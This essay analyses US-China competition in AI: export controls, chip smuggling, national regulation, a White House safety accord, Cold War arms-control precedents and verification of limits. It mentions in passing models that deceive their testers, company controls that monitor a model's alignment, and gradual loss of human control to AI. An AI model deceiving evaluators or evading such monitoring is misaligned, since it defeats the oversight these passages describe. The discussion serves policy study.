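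Countries that live off oil offer a partial comparison. A government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to bargain with them. Many political scientists think this helps autocrats survive. But the outcome is not inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

Competition between states is one of several pressures in the theory. A government that kept slower and more expensive human officials could fall behind a rival that replaced them. Companies face the same pressure from competitors at home, so disempowerment could happen even under a single world government. But rivalry between states makes disempowerment harder to stop, because a country that acts alone to limit the use of AI may lose wealth and military strength. Kulveit and colleagues therefore list international coordination among the remedies.

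The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that theories of this kind all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is questionable because people who lost their jobs and influence would probably notice and resist while they could still vote and disrupt the economy. A government facing widespread unrest might restrict AI, or the unrest itself might slow AI's development.

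The weakest premise is that people could not use AI to defend their own interests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that humanity would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system follow its users' intentions. Citizens could then ask their own systems to explain a law, detect manipulation or organise opposition. But the largest institutions would have far more computing power than ordinary citizens, and their systems would follow the institutions' intentions.

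### When every step is voluntary

To see what rivalry adds, suppose two governments can hand decisions to AI one area at a time. Each does so voluntarily, only when it expects to be better off, and can take any area back.

Let *b* be the benefit of using AI whatever the rival does, such as lower costs. Let *a* be the advantage that a country gains over a rival that still relies on people, and loses if only the rival uses AI. Let *c* be the loss of public control. Without a rival, a government hands over the decision if *b* > *c*. With a rival, it does so if *b* + *a* > *c*, whether or not the rival has already done it. The numbers here are invented:

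| Area | *b* | *a* | *c* | Hands over without a rival? | Hands over with a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking tax returns | 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Planning military operations | 1 | 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Setting the country's long-term aims | 1 | 2 | 10 | No | No |

In the middle row, both governments have voluntarily chosen to use AI, and neither gains an advantage. Each gets *b* − *c*, or −2, which neither wanted, whereas each would have had 0 if both had relied on people. If only one government returned the decisions to people, it would get −4.

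Voluntary steps do not always reduce autonomy. Someone who hires an accountant still controls their own money if they can judge the work and dismiss the accountant. A government likewise keeps control if its officials understand what the AI is doing and can take over again without too much difficulty. Taking over is likely to become harder, since officers who no longer plan operations will forget how, and new ones will never learn. The government's consent also differs from its citizens' consent, because ministers may care less than the public about the loss of public control.

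The thought experiment supports the argument from rivalry but also limits it. Rivalry changes the decision only where *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *a*, which is most likely in defence, intelligence and strategic industries. In schools, courts and welfare offices, where the advantage over a foreign rival is small, governments that hand decisions to AI will mostly do so to save money or improve the service. The experiment also assumes that AI makes a country more competitive, and a government that overestimated this effect would lose control without gaining an advantage.

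### Can rivalry protect autonomy?

Supporters of American leadership reply that losing to an authoritarian state would erode human autonomy more than competing with one. The evidence in *AI-tocracy* gives them some support because it suggests that Chinese authorities successfully use AI to suppress unrest. Katzke and Futerman would also prefer a world dominated by a democratic United States to one dominated by China, but they doubt that the United States would remain democratic after winning a race to superintelligence.

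The reply is strongest if the country that comes second would be ruled by the winner. Without a decisive advantage, China could lead in AI and still be unable to govern the United States, much as the United States has been unable to govern China. Americans would then be giving up some of their freedoms to avoid a mainly economic or military danger. Smaller democracies near China, especially Taiwan, have more to fear from a Chinese lead.

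A different reply is that several powers check one another. In 1742 David Hume wrote that neighbouring independent states favour learning because they limit both power and authority. Writers whose books the French monarchy banned could publish them in the Netherlands, and physicists who fled Hitler could work in Britain and America. If one government controlled the strongest AI everywhere, critics would have no other country to escape to.

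This is a good reason to fear a single winner, even a democratic one, so it supports a lasting balance of power more than a race. But such a balance mainly protects governments from one another. During the Cold War, neither superpower could conquer the other, yet hundreds of millions of people lived under dictatorships that one or the other supported.

Rivalry has also sometimes widened rights. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. That September, US President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to support votes for women as a measure vital to winning the war. During the Cold War, the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation helped communist propaganda, and in 1954 the court ruled segregated state schools unconstitutional.

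Rivalry alone was not enough. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people in the Second World War without giving them a free vote. In each of the successful cases, campaigners had been demanding the change for decades, and they gained more bargaining power because the state needed soldiers, munitions workers or a better reputation abroad.

AI could weaken that position. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Tom Davidson, says industrial nations needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive, and warns that AGI could reverse that trend. A state that replaces its workers and soldiers with AI and machines has less reason to offer its people anything in return for their labour or military service. Armies still need people, though. Ukraine built millions of drones in 2025 and was still short of soldiers.

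## Export controls, safety rules and other measures one state can take alone

Managed competition is rivalry under limits, rules and communication channels meant to prevent disaster. The United States and China would keep competing in AI, and the policy would succeed if the chance of war, large-scale misuse or loss of control fell. A longer American lead or a friendlier summit would count as success only if it reduced that chance.

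Some measures need an agreement, but a government can restrict exports, regulate its own companies, guard its laboratories and pay for research without its rival's consent. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so it is better to judge these measures by whether developers test their models for longer, whether the models become harder to steal, and whether officials hear about accidents soon enough to act.

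### The case for export controls

Supporters of export controls argue that frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips, so a rival that cannot buy them will progress more slowly. They expect this to extend the leading country's lead and give it more time to make its AI safe. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the controls' real target is compute, and that chips matter only as the means to it.

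The first step has largely worked. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The AI Futures Project put China's share of suitable chips at about 15% in 2024, and tentatively estimated that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

Analysts often count compute in H100 equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity and got 2.7 million. A colleague estimated how much work China's AI services do and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the colleague already knew the first figure and admits to a lot of guessing.

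### Chips made in China

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis also forecast 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, puts Huawei's output at 1–2% of American production. Both the Council on Foreign Relations analysis and the Institute for Progress favour strict controls.

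The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's chip production. It concluded that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for Huawei each year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is compatible with the lower forecasts because a finished AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch thinks will be Huawei's main bottleneck until about 2028. Controls on memory, and on the machines that make it, may therefore matter more in the next two years than controls on processors.

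Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

### Smuggled and rented chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check where a chip goes after its sale and who uses it, but provide no means of doing so. In October 2026 American police arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of Nvidia-equipped servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a way to track chips, notes that investigators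 in such cases have had to work from shipping and payment records months or years later.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute by its own count, or a quarter of ChinaTalk's larger total. Trade records lend some support to the claim that chips are being smuggled. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

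Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, apparently legally. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 rented data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggling another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

The American rule of November 2026 targets this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of compute. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centres already selling more access than that have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements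 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

The rule's effect will depend largely on how carefully data centres check who owns their customers. The rule could still cut off more compute than any crackdown on smuggling, because a large data centre is easier to find than a crate of chips.

### The H200 licences

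The United States has also loosened its controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to US customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and importers paid a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen American technology. Nvidia argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Huawei.

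Beijing then limited purchases by having its planning agency approve each one separately. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s at first, although Tom's Hardware understood that their American licences allowed each company to buy up to 100,000.

Reuters reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips would add roughly two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's whole output for 2026. But Nvidia's accounts show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough to buy about 80,000 H200s at around $30,000 each. Either the rest fall outside that quarter's sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

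Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the most outspoken supporter of selling to China, had left the company the week before.

### From fewer chips to a longer lead

The second step, from less compute to a longer lead, is harder to test because nobody knows how well Chinese developers would have done without the controls. ChinaTalk estimates that 16 times as much compute should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, which suggests that even a huge advantage in chips produces only a limited lead. The actual lead is shorter, and copying is one likely reason.

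In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from its Claude models. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax took about 13 million of these and DeepSeek only about 150,000. Outsiders cannot check these figures, which also don't measure how much each developer learned from the answers. But if the complaint is broadly right, chip controls do not stop developers from catching up at low cost by training on American models' answers, and American companies would have to prevent this by checking their customers' identities.

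U.S. export controls probably lengthen the country's AI lead over China, but only by months. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concludes that they can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

The third step has the least evidence behind it. No American law requires companies to spend more time on safety when the country is further ahead of China, and a company's lead over China does not protect it from its American competitors. The pauses of 2026 followed accidents, not growth in the lead.

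However, even a short lead could give American companies time to slow down. In Gan's model of three competing companies, halving the share of compute that each uses to make models more capable lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to about 22. An American lead of six to nine months would cover the extra four months or so if Chinese developers did not speed up meanwhile. But Washington would have to impose the slower pace on all the companies, and it has not tried to.

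### The dispute over side effects

Critics say the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that Chinese chip production sped up under the controls, and suggests that scarcity also encouraged the efficient methods behind China's open models. Investors seem to agree, as SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9% the day after the United States announced its November rule. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

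The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would protect Huawei's market whatever Washington did. China turned away most of the H200 chips it could have bought, which is good evidence for this. It had also been subsidising semiconductors through a state fund since 2014, long before the export controls. The controls have probably made self-sufficiency more urgent, especially for private Chinese companies that used to prefer Nvidia. But selling them H200s would not have ended Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, and it would have given them more compute while Huawei caught up.

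A related worry is retaliation. Under a tacit bargain since the 2025 truce, Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. In August 2026, after American measures on products from cotton to AI chips, China tightened checks on exports of drone parts to the United States and blacklisted seven American organisations, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). In November Beijing threatened countermeasures again but also extended its suspension of the minerals ban, and so far each side has held back measures that would do more damage.

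The controls may also make it harder to cooperate on safety. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that they upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except Taiwan. The November rule came out three days before a summit at which officials were due to discuss AI safety. Its timing may have owed more to American politics than to strategy. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy for President Biden, links it to the controversy around Huang. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blames domestic pressure and quarrels between departments. The controls have not prevented talks, but a rival that cannot predict the controls may doubt what it would gain from concessions.

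Chip controls are a reasonable way to gain a few months, but they are a poor safety policy by themselves. Whether the extra time reduces the danger depends on what the American government asks of its own companies.

### Can a competing state regulate?

Several countries competing over AI already regulate it, although some people argue that no country in a technology race can regulate at all without falling behind. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a weaker claim in 2026, when he argued that winning the race meant clearing away "bureaucratic hurdles" from US state legislatures, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

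| Rule | Main duty | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California, from January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | State officials, with no compulsory outside audit |
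| New York, from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Yes, up to $3 million for repeated violations | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois, from January 2026 | Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must disclose its use in decisions such as hiring | Yes | The state's human rights department |
| China, from August 2023 | Developers must pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public | Yes | The Cyberspace Administration |
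| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies set up controls and audits | No | The company's own team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

China is the supposed reason the United States cannot regulate AI, yet the Chinese government checks chatbots before release and its companies are still within months of the frontier. But these checks focus on political and other forbidden content, and they do not cover models that a company uses only internally, where a loss of control could begin.

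The European Union has fewer leading developers to protect, so regulation does less to weaken its position in the AI race. Even so, in July 2026 it postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. The duties for the most capable models remain and apply to any company that offers one in Europe. They automatically cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 is well above that threshold and DeepSeek-V3.1 is below it, so for now the duties mainly affect the leading developers.

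California is a better test because most of the leading American developers are based there. Its law has not visibly slowed them, partly because it mostly requires them to publish and report information and does not require them to delay a model. Illinois's law governs employers who use AI and has little to do with catastrophe, but it shows that a state can protect people from decisions made by machines without affecting the pace of research.

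The clearest case of rivalry weakening a rule is the federal order on AI oversight. Trump put off signing it in May 2026 because he feared it would reduce America's technological lead. The version he signed on 2 June lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The details of the reviews are confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them.

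Governments still regulate AI while competing over it. Competition seems to stop them mainly from passing rules that would hold back a powerful model, and those rules would also do the most to slow a race.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of protection:

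- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces much of the accord's text, which says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" later. For now, the accord carries no penalties. It also names no common auditor or standard test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could each pass a different audit.

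An audit could still do some good. An outside evaluator may find a fault that the company's staff missed or preferred not to report, and the board could no longer say it didn't know. A company that broke its public promise might face a case under American law on deceptive business practices. But as Gan notes, the accord leaves each company with as much to gain from speeding up as before. To change that, Congress would have to make the audits compulsory and let someone outside the company stop a release when a model fails.

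### Steps that help whatever the rival does

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit locks to American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code. The locks made an unauthorised explosion less likely whether or not the Soviet Union copied them. American officials later talked about them openly, hoping the Soviet Union would fit its own, since an accident with a Soviet weapon could also have started a war.

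Protecting model weights is similarly appealing because good security keeps thieves out whether they work for China or a criminal gang. It also makes caution easier, because a company that pauses development does not have to fear that a rival will steal its model and continue the work. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways of attacking a laboratory and concludes that companies would need government help to keep out the most capable states.

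US law on exporting AI models is unsettled. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a later letter nevertheless required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person. Licensing rules restrain companies that obey the law, but they don't prevent someone from breaking in and stealing the weights.

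Better security might make war more likely by depriving China of the alternative Karl Mueller described, which is to let the Americans build AGI and then steal it. This matters only if Chinese leaders believe AGI would be decisive, and it seems a smaller danger than letting frontier models leak.

Safety research can help even more if a government publishes the results. Suppose that the American and Chinese projects each carry an independent 10% chance of a disaster that would harm both countries. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19%. If new research halves the American risk, the total falls to 14.5%, even if China ignores the research. If the Americans publish it and it halves the Chinese risk too, the total falls to just under 10%.

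This holds only if neither country responds by taking more risk, and Stafford and colleagues showed that countries can respond that way. Some safety research also makes models more useful and so speeds up the race. Governments should therefore start with work that adds little capability, such as methods for detecting a model that deceives its testers. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, a tiny sum compared with the hundreds of billions that companies spend on data centres.

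Compulsory incident reporting is also useful, and it helps states prepare for agreements with each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing can warn each other about dangerous incidents, each will need a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report them. California already requires such reports, but there is no general federal requirement.

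## Agreements between rivals

A government can guard its laboratories and regulate its companies alone, but it cannot slow both countries down without the other's consent. Enemies have often kept agreements without trusting each other. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found the theory of arms control, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that rivals who both want to avoid a disaster have a reason to restrain themselves. Agreements of this kind are most likely to last under four conditions:

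- Both sides fear the same danger.
- Both gain more from the agreement than from acting freely.
- Each can see the other cheating in time to respond.
- Each could bear the loss if the other cheated anyway.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much early detection matters. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a month to each side, and a cheater gains an extra *g* a month until its rival finds out after *T* months and the agreement collapses. If each side values next month at 98% of this one, complying is better than cheating as long as *g* is less than 0.98ᵀ/(1 − 0.98ᵀ). That limit is about 16 when detection takes three months, 3.6 when it takes a year, and 0.9 when it takes three years.

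The calculation holds only if the cheater cannot use its head start to win outright. If it could, the later collapse of the agreement would not deter it, so the loss also has to be bearable.

### Four Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that the Soviet navy would not mistake the flight for an attack.

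The hotline easily met all four conditions because it cost almost nothing and didn't limit any weapons. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

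American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. In the incidents-at-sea agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships and to signal their manoeuvres. Neither navy had to give up any weapons, and a crew could see at once if the other side broke the rules. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

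The American and Chinese armed forces have similar arrangements. They discussed safety at sea in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November, according to Global Times (2026). These talks are less robust than those with the Soviet Union were, since China suspended the maritime meetings from August 2022 until 2024.

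In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two small sites for shooting down missiles, because both expected better defences would lead the other to build more missiles. A second agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Each government used its own satellites to check that the other complied, and both promised not to interfere with these satellites or hide launchers from them.

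The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, in a place where the treaty did not allow one, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. A radar of that size takes years to build, so the United States had plenty of time to respond, and one radar could not have protected the Soviet Union from American missiles.

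The launcher freeze had a more serious weakness, because it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. American engineers had already learned to put several on one missile, and Soviet engineers soon did the same. During the 1970s the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled, and the Soviet number more than doubled. An AI agreement that limited the number of chips but not what developers could do with each one would have the same weakness.

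The treaty banning biological weapons, also signed in 1972, had no reliable way to detect violations. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on tainted meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992 that the military was responsible. That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits ended after a few years amid quarrels over military sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

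The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating on biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons and had concluded that it did not need biological ones. AI work is also hard to inspect, but a government that expected AGI to be decisive would find a rival's cheating much harder to tolerate.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. The statement covers only the final decision, so both countries remain free to use AI in the warning systems and intelligence analysis that would inform it. It also provides no way to check that either side complies.

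Formal contact on AI resumed under Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on governing the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), which mentions a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs. At the Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant lines. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

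| | Washington's wording | Beijing's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

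The two texts match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together. However, the Chinese list never uses the term "super intelligence", which the White House says both countries agreed to use. Neither text commits the countries to any limits or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain.

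The Chinese list also includes a promised memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication. The American list includes Trump's argument for arms-control talks with both Russia and China, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side on relations with China, spoke about the plans in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

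### Has the dialogue met?

Chinese and US trade delegations had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI just before the Washington summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Both governments called the November meeting the "next exchange", so they seem to count those talks as the first.

It is unclear whether the Dialogue has met under its own name. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying "we have begun that important work". Shi and Liu's account of the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), says the two countries were "currently establishing" it. Trump said afterwards that he had discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen, but reports of the summit do not describe a separate session of officials.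 Most likely, the leaders talked but the regular meetings have yet to begin. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The unwritten promise on military AI

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions he gave of it: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

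Under the narrower version, a general could order an offensive and then let AI choose every target. "Involved" is also a weak word, since the soldiers who shot down a British aircraft with a Patriot missile in 2003 were involved in the decision but had about a minute to check whether the machine was right.

VOA points out that the promise appears in no written statement from the summit. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later, neither government had explained how it would work. The two governments did put other commitments in writing. On the day of the summit, they and Russia issued a four-point declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which promises talks on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI. Xi's public call to keep AI under human control is consistent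 with Bessent's account but much more general.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machines unless the two governments define which decisions people must make. He says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. An inspector could not tell from outside whether an officer had thought about an order or merely approved it. The understanding therefore depends on each leader not wanting a machine to start a war. Leaders probably feel this strongly about nuclear weapons but less so about drones and air defence, where speed wins battles.

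### What inspectors could check

Any agreement that limits AI development needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others keep their word. Chips are the best place to start. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, record their serial numbers and later check that they are where their owners say. Similar inspections took place under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, when American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

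Large data centres are also hard to hide, because their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers achieve perhaps 40% of that in training, so the run would take 20,000 of these chips about three months. With their cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw some 28 megawatts, as much power as more than 20,000 American homes use.

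A meter or a satellite can show that a data centre is busy, but not what it is computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check the records against the snapshots. The scheme could reveal the size of a training run without giving inspectors the finished model, but engineers would first have to build it into the chips and convince both governments that it contained no back door.

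Smaller projects are much harder to detect. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3.1 takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in about three and a half months while drawing 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres. New algorithms are even harder to detect, because a researcher can keep an important idea in a notebook or in their head. An agreement also could not recall models that developers had already published.

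Uncertainty about how many chips China already has is another problem. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the compute smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, roughly 65 times the 20,000 chips in the example. Inspectors would need an honest initial count from each government, and neither could easily prove that its count was honest.

### How better algorithms wear out a limit

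In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a model that needs 20,000 chips today would need 2,500 in two years and about 110 in five. A fixed limit on chips that at first kept everyone below a dangerous capability would therefore eventually stop working, even if everyone complied.

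To hold capability steady, the two governments would have to halve the permitted size of a training run every eight months. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller projects, eventually ones that fit in a single room. The eight-month figure is uncertain, and anything from five to 14 months is plausible. If each halving took 14 months, a developer would still need about 1,000 chips after five years.

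A limit on compute would probably slow this progress too, because researchers use many chips to test new ideas. AI systems that can do research might speed it up again. In either case, a compute limit gives people a few years, and its value depends on how much safety research they do in that time.

### When self-interest is enough

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two rivals would voluntarily hold back. Their model is about firms, though they think it may also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own AI advances and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at *g*, a fraction of a firm's maximum speed of AI development. The danger of racing is *λ*, the yearly risk of disaster that would make a future exactly as unattractive as the one the firms face if they race.

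Two equally advanced firms at the edge of what is safe do better by keeping pace with safety knowledge together than by racing together if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by going slowly. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI could, holding back is better for both once the danger exceeds about 5% a year. If safety knowledge advances at 80% of AI's top speed, the threshold falls to 2%. Safety research therefore reduces the profit growth that firms give up by holding back, as well as making AI less dangerous.

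But research alone does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can remain stuck in a race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI, because each expects the other to race. An agreement could help by changing those expectations, even without penalties for breaking it. The prospect of both firms returning to the race can deter cheating, much as in the calculation at the start of this section.

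The formula includes only profits. Governments also care about the lives that would be lost in a disaster, which should make them more willing to hold back than the firms in the model. But they hide military work more carefully than companies hide products, which makes cheating more tempting.

They also assume that the danger depends on how far existing AI is ahead of safety knowledge, so the risk continues during a pause until safety knowledge catches up. If two governments stopped development only after a major accident, they would still face the risk from the systems they had already built.

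### Four kinds of agreement

| Proposal | What each side gives up | What the other side has to check | Loss if the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Some secrecy about failures | Very little | Small: a late or false warning |
| Shared testing | Some knowledge of how to find dangerous abilities | Whether the tested model is the real one | Small to moderate |
| Verified slowdown | Progress, and privacy in its data centres | Chips, sites and large training runs | Large if the cheater gets far ahead |
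| International monopoly | National control of frontier AI | All large-scale AI work, everywhere | Potentially decisive |

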